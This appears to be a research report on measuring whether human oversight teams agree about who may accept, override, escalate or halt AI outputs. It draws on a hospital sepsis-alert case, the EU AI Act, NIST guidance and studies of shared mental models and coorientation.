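# Measuring whether human oversight teams agree on who may act on AI outputs

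## Why it matters whether overseers agree on who may act

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people watch what an AI system produces and step in when something is wrong. The work usually falls to several people, who in a hospital might be a bedside nurse, a supervising nurse, a doctor and the engineer who maintains the software. They may have different beliefs about who may accept the system's output, who may override it, who should pass it on and who may switch the system off. Researchers who study teams have methods for eliciting such beliefs and scoring how closely they match, and have tried them on army units and on students flying simulated combat missions. Researchers could use the same methods to test whether overseers agree about who may act, and whether teams that disagree make more mistakes.

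In this report, an AI output is anything an AI system produces that someone could act on, such as an alert, a score, a match, a recommendation, or an action that an AI agent proposes or takes. An oversight team is the people who together monitor the system and can intervene, even if they work in different units. Decision authority is a person's or role's permission to take a given action on a given kind of AI output under given conditions.

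### A sepsis alert in an emergency department

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, which went to press in January 2026, describes a case recounted by Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. A few years earlier, he was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that staff try to treat early. The charge nurse, who supervises the other nurses on a shift, told Hart to take her to a room at once, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Because her kidneys were not keeping up, he warned that the usual volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway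 because of the alert, but Hart refused. A physician who had overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

The three behaved as if they held different beliefs about what the alert required of them. The charge nurse acted as if the alert and the protocol settled the treatment and Hart only had to carry it out. Hart acted as if a nurse who has examined the patient may decline. The physician acted as if the choice belonged to a doctor, regardless of the nurses' views. These beliefs are inferred from behaviour, and from one side's account of it, since the hospital said it could not comment on a specific case. Someone would have had to ask all three to know what they believed. Still, the charge nurse reportedly insisted because of the alert, not because of a different view of the patient's kidneys, which suggests that the disagreement was at least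 partly about authority.

Chance also played a part, because the physician happened to be close enough to overhear the conversation and came in. If the physician had been in another room, the treatment would probably have depended on which nurse gave way.

St. Rose told Scientific American that AI supports, and does not supersede, the judgement of its "care teams". Kaiser Permanente likewise said that decisions remain with care teams at its hospital in Modesto, California, where policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team. These statements put people above software but don't specify which member of the care team decides when its members disagree. Staff can also be unsure what an alert requires them to do. When UC Davis Health was about to introduce a wearable monitor on a transplant unit, nurses wanted to know how quickly they were expected to respond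 to its alerts. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, told the magazine that the leadership had few clear answers.

### What oversight consists of, and why several people share it

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller definition of human oversight, developed by researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law who met at a seminar in Germany in 2025. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. They may correct an output, halt a process, flag a case, escalate a decision, or have the system retrained or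 redesigned. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

Gaube and colleagues divide human oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, people deal with single outputs before they do damage, as when a radiologist corrects an error in an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, people look across many cases. For example, a system designer might notice that a model's performance is drifting and retrain it. In compliance oversight, people enforce legal and contractual obligations, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining. The layers describe roles, so one person can work in two of them, like a radiologist who overrides a report and also tells the developers about the pattern of errors.

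Organisations spread these tasks over several people because different people can notice and fix different problems. The nurse at the bedside can see a catheter that the model's designer will never see. The designer can see that the alert misfires for a whole class of patients, which no single case would reveal. The designer can also change the model, which the nurse cannot do. Some risks, such as unfair treatment of a group, show up only in aggregate data gathered over days or weeks. Organisations are now designing such arrangements explicitly, partly because Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act calls for natural persons to oversee high-risk systems.

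When several people share oversight, each may do less because the others could act instead. Gaube and colleagues found a risk of this "diffusion of responsibility" in a hiring example, one of four cases they used to test a template for documenting oversight. In the example, an AI system transcribes applicants' recorded interviews and scores each applicant's fit for the job from 0 to 100 per cent. It performs worse when the sound is poor, and worse still when the applicant's first language is also not English. Writing down the roles and decision thresholds revealed the risk between two formally designated overseers.

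They do not say which two overseers they mean, but the completed template suggests how the problem could arise. It lists a hiring manager who checks individual applicants, a technician who watches the system's benchmarks, and compliance officers who judge whether a reported problem is a fairness issue. The hiring manager may ignore the AI score and assess the applicant independently, and the technician and the compliance officers may each stop the scoring module. All of them are expected to use their own discretion and report to one another. Suppose scores for non-native speakers begin to fall. The technician reports the shift and waits for a ruling on fairness, while the compliance officers assume that a technician who was really worried would already have stopped the module. The module keeps running because the rules allow either of them to stop it but don't require anyone to.

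This was an exercise on paper, and nobody observed it happening in a firm. In the same exercise for air traffic control, the template similarly lists unclear responsibilities between controllers and their supervisor as a risk to real-time oversight. The general framework also includes authority among the things that enable an overseer to intervene, alongside skill, willingness, awareness of the situation and coordination with other overseers. Gaube and colleagues define authority as having been granted access or permission. Whether it has been granted is a fact about the organisation, but how a person responds to an alert depends on what that person and the other overseers believe has been granted.

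Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight is better understood through relations among people than through the relation between an AI system and its designated human. The essay draws on sociological work that treats expertise as something people produce through interaction. If a radiologist's or a judge's expertise depends on interaction with others, so does their capacity to oversee a system. Banks singles out relations among the professionals who use a system, between them and its developers, and between them and the people their decisions affect. AI may weaken relations among professionals, because a confident-looking score or text gives them less reason to consult a colleague.

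The essay proposes a theory without testing it and covers more than authority, but it contains a useful warning for anyone measuring agreement. Banks thinks professionals should maintain their relationships with each other, especially when these involve conflict. Hart's objection was a conflict, and by his account it protected the patient. Overseers who disagree about whether an output is right may be doing their job well. Disputes over who is entitled to settle that question are separate, and a team can have many disputes about outputs but very few about authority.

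### Mental models and shared mental models

The methods for studying such beliefs come from research on mental models. A mental model is a person's organised beliefs about how something works, which the person uses to explain and predict it. Andrews and colleagues (2022), in *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, trace the idea to Kenneth Craik, who wrote of "small-scale models" of reality in 1943, and to Johnson-Laird, who developed it into a theory in the early 1980s. Mental models simplify, and they can be wrong for years without causing trouble. A well-known example is the calculator user who presses the clear key many more times than necessary. A mistaken belief about authority could last just as long if no case tests it.

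Around 1990 Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse extended the idea of mental models to teams. They were interested in training and in how expert teams coordinate so smoothly. They proposed that the members' mental models overlap. Researchers call this overlap a shared mental model. People who understand the task and each other's part in it in the same way can predict what a teammate will need or do without discussing it. This research was often set in the military. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas worked at a US Navy training centre in Orlando, and their paper *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness* uses the idea to explain how a team keeps track of a changing situation.

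The researchers who introduced the idea of team mental models distinguished four things that team members can have mental models of. The descriptions below follow *Team mental models and team performance* (Lim and Klein, 2006), and the examples apply them to the sepsis case.

| Content | What it covers | Example from the sepsis case |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The technology the team uses | What data the alert draws on and how often it is wrong |
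| Task | Procedures, strategies, contingencies and conditions | How to treat suspected sepsis when the kidneys are failing |
| Team interaction | Members' responsibilities, norms and patterns of interaction | Who may set the alert aside, and who must hear about it |
| Team members | Each other's knowledge, skills, attitudes, strengths and weaknesses | How much Hart knows about dialysis patients |

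Decision authority fits best under team interaction, which Andrews and colleagues sum up as "what do we expect of each other", but the border between interaction and task is not sharp. *The Five-Factor Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale* (van Rensburg, Santos and colleagues, 2022) puts members' responsibilities under interaction but their duties under the task, which it renames "execution". Some overseers will have learned who may override an alert from a clinical procedure, others from how the ward works. Whether researchers ask about authority separately matters more than which heading they put it under.

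Studies of shared mental models often group views on authority with other views about the team. *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues, 2000), an early test with 56 pairs of undergraduates in a flight-combat simulation, used two broad categories of content, the task and the team, and many later studies did the same. van Rensburg and colleagues object that how members should communicate and where expertise lies in the team hardly belong to one construct. Such a broad score can also hide disagreement about authority. The teamwork statements that Lim and Klein gave soldiers in the Singapore Army included "Team members trust each other" and "Team members accept decisions made by the leader". A team could hold closely matching views on trust and still differ about when the leader's word is final. Those soldiers had a sergeant in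 common, whereas the hiring manager, the technician and the compliance officers in the hiring example may have no common superior below senior management.

Research on human-AI teams has used shared mental models for another purpose, to help a person and an AI system predict each other. The basic model in Andrews and colleagues has one human and one artificial teammate, and extends to larger groups pair by pair. Their review found that, as of 2022, no version of the idea for human-AI teams had been quantitatively linked to better team performance. Measurement was part of the problem. In one set of experiments that reported benefits, only the robots shared a model, and the researchers did not elicit the human's mental model.

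This literature covers authority only briefly. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reports general acceptance that the human should be in charge of the team, and its committee rejects the idea that calling an AI system a teammate gives it the same authority as a person. That is enough when one human is present, but in a team with four, "the human" could be any of them. The question here therefore concerns only the humans. The AI system supplies the outputs, and agreement is the degree to which its overseers give the same answer about who holds authority.

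### The claim and the reasons to doubt it

The claim to be tested is that disagreement about who may act can be measured, and that the resulting score predicts oversight failures. To produce the score, an investigator presents concrete cases to the members of an oversight team, records who each member thinks may act, and converts the answers into a number. An oversight failure occurs when a harmful or wrong AI output takes effect although someone could have stopped it, or when an intervention is late, contradicts another intervention or lacks authorisation.

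If each overseer thinks the decision belongs to somebody else, nobody acts and the output stands. If two overseers each think the decision is theirs, they may issue opposite instructions or lose time arguing while a patient waits. But such disagreement may have little effect in practice. People who give different answers to a questionnaire may settle the matter in a minute of conversation, as the staff in Hart's account more or less did. Most of the evidence also comes from teams that had no AI system to oversee.

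Overseers can also agree on a mistaken belief about who may act. Lim and Klein quote Mathieu and colleagues' remark that "Similarity does not equal quality". If Hart had shared the charge nurse's apparent belief that the alert settled the treatment, the two nurses would have agreed about authority, and the woman would have received the fluids. A useful measure therefore has to record what overseers believe as well as whether their beliefs match, and compare those beliefs with the organisation's actual rule.

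## What decision authority over an AI output consists of

An investigator needs a precise version of the organisation's actual rule before comparing overseers' beliefs with it. "Decisions rest with the care team", for example, is too vague.

### A rule with five parts

A precise rule specifies who it applies to, which kind of output and which action it covers, and under what conditions. It can name a person or a role, such as the nurse assigned to the patient. It also specifies whether that person may take the action, must take it, must not take it, or may take it only after consulting someone else.

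Six actions cover most of what an overseer can do. Accepting an output means letting it take effect, and overriding it means discarding or replacing it. An overseer can also delay an output or escalate it to somebody else. Halting stops the system itself, which affects every later output, and restarting returns the system to service. An organisation may want to give these permissions to different people. For example, a hospital might let any nurse halt a monitoring system that is malfunctioning, but let only the engineer restart it.

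The table shows two invented rules in this form, one for a hospital and one for a software agent that writes and runs code.

| Part | Hospital rule | Software agent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The nurse assigned to the patient | The engineer on call |
| Output | A sepsis alert for that patient | The agent's proposal to delete records from a live customer database |
| Action | Override | Accept |
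| Conditions | The nurse has examined the patient and found a reason why the standard treatment could do harm | A backup less than 24 hours old exists |
| Force | May | Only after consulting the owner of the database |

Each rule covers a single action. The hospital rule lets the nurse set the alert aside, but a separate rule would cover whether she has to tell a doctor, perhaps by requiring her to escalate within ten minutes. The software rule requires consultation, which is weaker than approval, so the engineer may still go ahead if the database owner objects. If the organisation wants the owner's objection to be final, it should give the owner the authority to accept and leave the engineer only the task of asking.

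California's Assembly Bill 2575 included a rule of this form. It would have required hospitals to notify staff that a worker providing direct patient care may override the output of a clinical decision support system (software that informs decisions about treatment). The analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 2575* (2026), shows how an amendment narrowed the conditions. The worker originally had to judge the override "appropriate for the patient", but the amended wording required the worker to judge it necessary to meet the applicable standard of care or to comply with the law. A nurse who thought another treatment slightly better for her patient would have had authority to override under the earlier wording, but probably not under the later one.

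Hospitals opposed the bill, and their objections show why it matters who holds the authority. In July, the California Hospital Association wrote in *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575* (2026) that clinicians already "hold full authority over care decisions". A coalition objected, in a letter on the association's website, that the bill would give a health care worker "unrestrained authority to override" an output without review or supervision. Both statements can be true if "clinicians" means the staff as a body, with doctors supervising nurses, and "a health care worker" means any one of them. "Unrestrained" is harder to defend, since the April text of the bill attached conditions.

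Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he objected that its ban on retaliation would have required the state's Labor Commissioner to rule on clinical standards. He signed another bill, AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve a licensed clinician's independent professional judgement. Nonalgorithmic points out that leaving the judgement to the clinician does not settle what happens when using it means resisting a system that the institution has bought and encouraged everyone to use.

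### Responsibility, accountability, competence, access and influence

In ordinary speech, "authority" often covers several things besides permission. A person can have any of them and still not be permitted to act.

Responsibility is the duty to carry out a task. A technician may be responsible for watching a screening system overnight but only be allowed to phone the manager about a fault.

Accountability means having to answer for the result. Assembly member Ortega, who wrote AB 2575, told Capitol Weekly that health workers face a "double bind" because they get blamed if they follow a wrong output and risk retaliation if they override it. The bill dealt with accountability separately from the permission to override. It would have stopped developers and hospitals from arguing in court that they weren't liable because a worker had failed to override an output. Without such a provision, a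 hospital could discourage nurses from overriding alerts and later try to blame a nurse who didn't override one.

Competence is the ability to judge the output well. A kidney specialist visiting from another hospital may know better than anyone on the ward whether a patient can tolerate fluid, but not be allowed to change that patient's treatment. Someone can also have permission to override an output but lack the confidence or skill to do so.

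Technical access is the practical means to act. An engineer's password may let her switch off a hiring model that only the compliance officer is allowed to halt. A manager may have permission to override a system but no technical means of doing so. In *AI Comes for Nursing*, Wells and Park (2026) describe a fictional nurse, a composite of real nurses' experiences, who spends a week looking for anyone on staff able to override the AI system that schedules shifts. In a hospital like hers, some manager might well have formal permission to override it. Gaube and colleagues define authority as access or permission that someone has been granted, which covers both technical access and permission. A measure of agreement should separate the two, because an engineer who uses her password without permission is making an unauthorised intervention.

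Informal influence is the power to get one's way without a rule that grants it. A nurse with twenty years on the ward may settle every argument about alerts, even though the protocol gives her no more say than a colleague who started last month.

### Formal, real and perceived authority

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. A superior with formal authority can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but she usually won't if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

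In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects whose merits neither knows at first. Both investigate, and the superior learns the merits with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the superior is informed, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends the one he prefers and she approves it, because choosing blindly could be worse. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The superior therefore has real authority with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

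The superior's expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

where *B* is her gain from the project she likes best, *α* is the fraction of that gain she can expect when the subordinate chooses, and *g*(*E*) is what the investigation costs her. If *α* is close to 1, the two want nearly the same thing, and she loses little by approving what he recommends.

The model can describe a doctor who has the formal right to decide about alerts and a nurse who recommends what to do. Suppose the doctor learns enough to judge 20 per cent of alerts herself, and the nurse learns enough to judge 90 per cent. The doctor then follows the nurse's recommendation in 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, of cases. In the remaining 8 per cent, neither knows enough to judge. If the hospital gives the doctor more patients, so that she can judge only 5 per cent of alerts, the nurse's share rises to 85.5 per cent, even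 if he works no harder and the written rule stays the same. Aghion and Tirole list overload among the factors that increase a subordinate's real authority, along with urgent decisions and having several superiors.

The model fits oversight of AI imperfectly. In the model, when neither party knows anything, they do nothing and neither gain nor lose by it. On a ward, the alert is already on the screen with a protocol attached, and a doctor and nurse who both lack information will probably follow it. The output then determines the treatment, although both of them could have stopped it. The model also starts from a contract that gives one party formal authority, so the parties have no reason to disagree about who holds it, but in a hospital the doctor and nurse may disagree.

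Perceived authority is a person's belief about who holds authority, and this belief is what a survey measures. It can differ from both formal and real authority. A protocol might let nurses override an alert after examining the patient, while in practice the doctor decides every case and a newly hired nurse believes that everyone has to follow the alert. Beliefs also affect whether someone can use a permission. Under Herbert Simon's 1951 definition, which Aghion and Tirole quote, a boss has authority over a worker if the worker accepts the boss's choices, within limits. A nurse whose colleagues don't believe that she may override an alert will have trouble overriding it, even if the protocol allows it.

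A survey therefore has to specify which kind of authority each question covers. If two nurses are asked "Who decides about this alert?", one might name the doctor because the protocol gives the doctor that decision, and the other might name herself because the doctor always agrees with her. They would appear to disagree even though they believe the same things about their ward. Asking who is permitted to override the alert removes most of that ambiguity, and a separate question can cover whose view usually prevails.

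### The sepsis alert at UC Davis

Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, and her employer publicly gave different descriptions of her authority over an AI alert. The Wall Street Journal reported the case on 15 June 2023, and Becker's Hospital Review summarised the report in *Nurses vs. AI*. The alert flagged one of Beebe's cancer patients for sepsis. She was sure that it was wrong and that the algorithm had not taken his leukaemia into account. She drew blood anyway, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs. The test came back negative.

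Beebe said hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol once a patient was flagged. She would have needed a physician's approval to override the alert, and she could have been disciplined if she was wrong. The medical center told the Journal that such protocols, including taking blood after a sepsis alert, were recommended but not required. It said a nurse who felt strongly that a protocol made no sense for a patient should use clinical judgement and contact the physician. It also said it would not discipline a nurse for overriding an algorithm unless she did something "blatantly against standards of care".

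Written in the five-part form, Beebe's account and the hospital's agree on who, which output and which action: a bedside nurse, a sepsis alert, and overriding it by not drawing blood. They differ on the force and the conditions. According to Beebe, a nurse must not override the alert unless a physician has approved. According to the hospital, she may override it if she feels strongly enough, and should contact the physician. The hospital's account doesn't specify whether she may leave the blood undrawn while she waits for the physician to call back, or whether the physician can order the test over her objection. The hospital added that ultimate authority "resides with the human physicians and nurses", but did not rank the two professions.

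The two accounts don't establish which rule the ward followed. Beebe may have misunderstood the protocol, or her managers may have enforced it more strictly than the hospital described it to a reporter. In the second case, she had formal authority but could not safely use it. Her account is good evidence of perceived authority, because she acted on her belief even though doing so did her patient some harm. But she is only one nurse, and others on the unit may have believed something else. The negative test doesn't show that drawing blood was a mistake, since sensible precautions often turn out to have been unnecessary.

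The Journal also reported that some nurses and clinicians felt pressure from hospital administrators to defer to algorithms. The summary in Becker's Hospital Review attributes this pressure to clinicians in general, so it should not count as evidence about UC Davis. National Nurses United, a union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24 per cent said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of those roughly 250 nurses, 17 per cent said they were allowed to override the algorithm, 31 per cent said they weren't, and 34 per cent said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. These figures show what the nurses believed about their authority, and all of them could have been right if they worked under different rules. The survey can't show disagreement or error without answers from several nurses on the same ward and a copy of the ward's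 rule.

### What the EU AI Act and the NIST framework require

European law requires overseers to have authority but leaves most of its content to the organisation that uses the system. Article 14 of the EU AI Act deals mainly with how providers design high-risk systems. The people assigned to oversee such a system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to decide not to use it and to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar means. These two sets of powers are close to the distinction between overriding and halting. Article 14 makes sure that overseers have the means to exercise these powers, but it doesn't determine which of several overseers may do so.

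Article 26 of the Act deals with permission. Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support. The Act thus treats authority and competence as different things. It doesn't list the decisions that the authority must cover, and paragraph 3 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and activities. Paragraph 5 requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present certain risks, but this duty falls on the organisation, which must decide who inside it gives the order. McClune (2026) complains about such requirements in the opinion article *AI's human in the loop means you*: "Nobody says who exactly the person is."

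Article 14(5) sets a more specific rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Either of two assigned checkers can therefore block action by declining to confirm, although their checks may not be truly independent. The deployer still has to settle who picks the checkers, whether it may look for a third when one refuses, and who decides what to do about a confirmed match. The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

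None of these duties applies yet. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the dates as amended in July 2026. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in biometrics and employment, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, so Article 14(5) will apply from then. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. The National Law Review counts medical devices among these products, so this date would apply to a sepsis alert that forms part of one. Under the amending act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), most systems in use before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

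The amended Act provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, which could define "authority". Compliance will be difficult to check either way. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes setting clear standards for "effective" oversight as an unsolved problem.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework calls for organisations to document roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for managing AI risks, and to make them clear to individuals and teams throughout the organisation. It also calls for people to understand whose task it is to override, disengage or deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. This is closer than the EU provisions to what a survey of overseers would measure,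 because documentation isn't enough unless staff understand what it means for them. However, the framework covers roles and responsibilities more than permissions, and it leaves organisations to decide who may do what and how to check whether staff have understood.

### Defaults, pre-approved actions and emergencies

Some AI outputs take effect unless somebody objects. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of a hospital alert that automatically called the rapid response team, the staff who attend patients in sudden decline. The system was associated with more calls to the team and fewer inpatient deaths. This association is a reason not to assume that a person should have to approve every output first, though it doesn't prove that the automatic calls saved lives.

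When an output takes effect automatically, nobody needs permission to accept it. It matters who may override or delay it, and the time limit for doing so is one of the rule's conditions. The default also determines what happens when everyone believes the decision is somebody else's. The automatic alert goes ahead, whereas a face match under Article 14(5) leads to no action because it lacks two confirmations. An investigator therefore needs to know a system's default to judge whether a mistaken belief about who decides is dangerous.

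With pre-approved actions, the decision comes before the output. The National Academies describe "Playbook" control, in which an operator chooses from a set of preset behaviours and the automation fills in some of the details. In effect, the operator accepts a class of outputs before seeing any of them. A software team might do the same by letting a coding agent run tests and delete temporary files without asking. Suppose one night the agent starts deleting a folder it has wrongly classed as temporary. The team leader who approved such deletions is asleep, but the engineer on call sees what is happening. The leader's permission to accept was valid, but it doesn't settle whether the engineer may halt the agent.

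The five-part form can handle this if the organisation writes separate rules for approving a class of actions, interrupting an action in that class, and withdrawing the approval. The rules also have to cover changes in how much the system may do without approval. The National Academies distinguish adaptable automation, in which the operator sets the level of automation, from adaptive automation, in which the system sets it. With adaptive automation, the set of outputs that need an overseer's approval may shrink during her shift without any colleague deciding that it should.

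Emergency powers change who may act, or allow a person to act first and get permission later. Article 26(10) of the AI Act allows the second for police who use biometric identification on recorded material in a targeted search for a suspect. They must request authorisation from a court or a suitable administrative body beforehand, or without undue delay and within 48 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to that use. An officer may therefore use the system for up to two days under a permission that someone else can still refuse. A written version of the rule has to include the deadline and what happens after a refusal. Otherwise, two officers could both describe the rule correctly and still disagree about whether a search is currently authorised.

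Some emergencies leave no time for a person to decide. US Air Force fighters carry a system that takes over the flight controls when it detects an imminent collision with the ground. The National Academies report that it has been credited with saving several lives but may make pilots complacent. People decide beforehand who has authority, by choosing the conditions under which the system takes control and whether the pilot can override it.

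On a ward there is usually time for someone to judge whether an emergency exists, and the rule has to name that person. Suppose nurses may override any alert in an emergency but otherwise need a doctor's approval. Two nurses who know this rule perfectly can still disagree about whether one of them may act, because they make different clinical judgments about whether the patient is in immediate danger. A survey that leaves the patient's condition vague could make this look like a disagreement about authority. If the survey describes the condition and states that it counts as an emergency, the nurses' answers should match.

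## What it means for a team to share an understanding of authority

Two nurses who give the same answer to a question about authority agree with each other, but they may both be wrong about the hospital's rule or about what their colleagues believe. A team can also be confident that its members agree when nobody has asked them.

An investigator therefore has four properties to measure: agreement, accuracy, mutual awareness and perceived agreement. Accuracy is how closely members' answers match the organisation's actual rule. Mutual awareness is how well members know what the others believe about authority. Perceived agreement is how much they think the others share their view, whether or not the others do.

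### The coorientation model

Communication researchers drew most of these distinctions half a century ago. In 1953 Newcomb used "coorientation" for a situation in which two people have attitudes towards each other and towards the same object. McLeod and Chaffee turned the idea into a method of measurement in the early 1970s. *The Political Coorientation of Young Adults in Voluntary Associations* (Eveland and Hutchens, 2012) describes this method and applies it to student groups.

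The investigator asks each of two people what they think about the same object and what they think the other person thinks about it. Comparing the four answers gives five measures. Agreement compares the two people's own views, so each pair has one agreement score. Congruency compares a person's own view with their guess about the other's view, and accuracy compares that guess with the other person's actual view. Each person has their own congruency and accuracy scores.

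McLeod and Chaffee use "congruency" for what is called perceived agreement here, and "accuracy" for what is called mutual awareness. In this report, accuracy means that a person's view of authority matches the official rule. McLeod and Chaffee didn't need to make that comparison, and no official rule exists for the choice of candidate that Eveland and Hutchens studied. Organisations usually have a rule about authority, so an investigator can check people's views against it.

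Suppose an investigator asks a nurse and a doctor whether nurses may override a sepsis alert without calling a doctor. The nurse thinks they may, and expects the doctor to say the same. The doctor thinks they may not, but knows that the nurse believes otherwise. So the nurse wrongly thinks they agree. If the written protocol requires a call, only the doctor is right about the rule. He could warn her before the next alert, but she has no reason to ask him.

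Three answers matter for each person: her own view, her guess about a colleague's view, and the colleague's actual view. If two pairs of these match, the third must too. On a yes-or-no question, either all three answers are the same or exactly one pair matches.

Mutual awareness is easy to overestimate, because someone who assumes that colleagues think as she does will be right about every colleague who agrees with her. Eveland and Hutchens cite a 1995 study by Huckfeldt and Sprague, in which people were right about the vote of someone they knew about 90 per cent of the time if the two had the same preference, but only about 60 per cent if they didn't. The situations in which members disagree are therefore the best test of whether they know each other's beliefs.

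Eveland and Hutchens surveyed 502 members of 25 student groups after the 2008 US presidential election. Members who talked to each other more often knew more about each other's choice of candidate, although this depended heavily on how similar the group's preferences were. If the same holds for beliefs about authority, a night nurse and a software engineer who never meet will know little about what the other believes.

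### How the four properties come apart

Suppose five analysts at a bank review payments that an AI system has held as suspicious. For years any analyst could release a payment. In the spring the bank began to require a supervisor's approval for payments above 10,000 euros, and announced the change in an email that all five overlooked. The analysts still agree that any of them can release any payment, and they know that they agree, but they are wrong. They won't discover the mistake by talking to each other, because every colleague will confirm the old rule, so someone has to compare their answers with the current rule.

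A team can also agree without knowing it. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where members of a group systematically misjudge what their peers privately think, feel or do. The review *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) describes an early example from Daniel Katz's research on students, published in 1931. Most white fraternity members said privately that they did not object to admitting racial minorities, but they consistently voted to exclude them. They thought most other members objected. A more familiar example is a lecture where confused students ask no questions because each sees no other hand up and concludes that everyone else has understood.

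The same could happen on a ward where every nurse correctly believes that she may override an alert. Each nurse sees the others following the alerts and infers that they think they have to. Nobody overrides an alert, because each nurse expects her colleagues to object, even though they all agree about who may override and are all correct. An outspoken colleague can make this worse. According to *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, prison guards and prisoners with the most hardline views tended to present themselves as spokesmen, and their peers overestimated how hardline the whole group was. A charge nurse who loudly insists on the protocol could mislead a ward in the same way, though the review does not discuss beliefs about authority at work.

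In a third team, everyone feels sure that the team agrees because the subject has never come up. Two engineers take turns supervising a coding agent. One thinks that either of them may halt it at any time, and the other thinks that only the team leader may. Each assumes that their own view is obvious, and they probably won't discover the difference until the agent does something alarming. People often overestimate how widely others share their views, which psychologists call false consensus. In *Who's with Me?*, Flynn and Wiltermuth (2010) found this tendency for ethical questions in samples of graduate business students, executive students and employees. It was stronger among people who linked otherwise unconnected colleagues in an advice network. If the same is true for questions of authority, the coordinator whom everyone consults may be a poor judge of whether the team agrees.

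False consensus and pluralistic ignorance can occur in the same team, but they affect the team's average guess differently. With false consensus, each person's guess about her teammates' opinions leans towards her own, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out and an investigator who looks only at the average could miss the problem. With pluralistic ignorance, most people are wrong in the same direction, so the average is wrong too.

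Mutual awareness can be present when the other properties are missing. For example, a technician and a compliance officer might have argued for months about which of them has the authority to halt a hiring model, and each can state the other's position exactly. At least one of them is wrong, but both know what they disagree about and can ask their employer to settle it.

Accuracy is harder to separate from agreement. When a rule has one correct reading, members who all understand it correctly also agree with each other. If they disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

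Disagreement about authority was common long before AI. *Communicative Competence and the Predisposition to Communicate as Determinants of Coorientational Accuracy* (Bachman, 1981) cites a 1972 study by Boyd and Jensen of 1,000 manufacturing firms, in which first-line supervisors and their subordinates differed significantly over how far a subordinate's authority went. Boyd and Jensen concluded that supervisors were not explaining the limits well, or that subordinates were not asking when instructions were vague. Bachman then surveyed 107 pairs of supervisors and subordinates at one manufacturer about the unwritten rules for communicating with each other. The supervisor's communication skill best predicted whether the two agreed and how well each could predict the other's answers.

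### Authority gaps and authority overlaps

Disagreement about authority can lead to opposite errors. An authority gap is a decision situation in which no member believes they may act. An authority overlap is one in which two or more members each believe the decision is theirs alone. The table shows how both could arise if the hiring model began to mark down non-native speakers and someone had to decide whether to halt it.

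| The technician believes | The compliance officer believes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the compliance officer may halt it | Only the technician may halt it | Disagreement and a gap |
| Only the technician may halt it | Only the compliance officer may halt it | Disagreement and an overlap |
| Only the head of personnel may halt it | Only the head of personnel may halt it | Agreement and a gap between these two |
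| Either of them may halt it | Either of them may halt it | Agreement, with neither a gap nor an overlap |

The likely error in a gap is that nobody acts and the model keeps scoring applicants, while in an overlap it is that people act against each other. For example, the technician halts the model, and the compliance officer restarts it because she wanted it to run for another day while she collected evidence.

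An overlap always involves disagreement, because two people cannot both be the only one entitled to decide, but a gap can exist even when overseers agree completely. For example, two overseers might both believe that only the head of personnel may halt the model. That is harmless if she is available, but not if she left last month. An agreement score alone would not detect this problem, so an investigator has to count gaps separately.

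A remedy for one problem can cause the other. A manager who tells everybody to step in whenever something looks wrong will close some gaps but may create overlaps. If she instead tells staff to keep strictly to their own jobs, she may open gaps.

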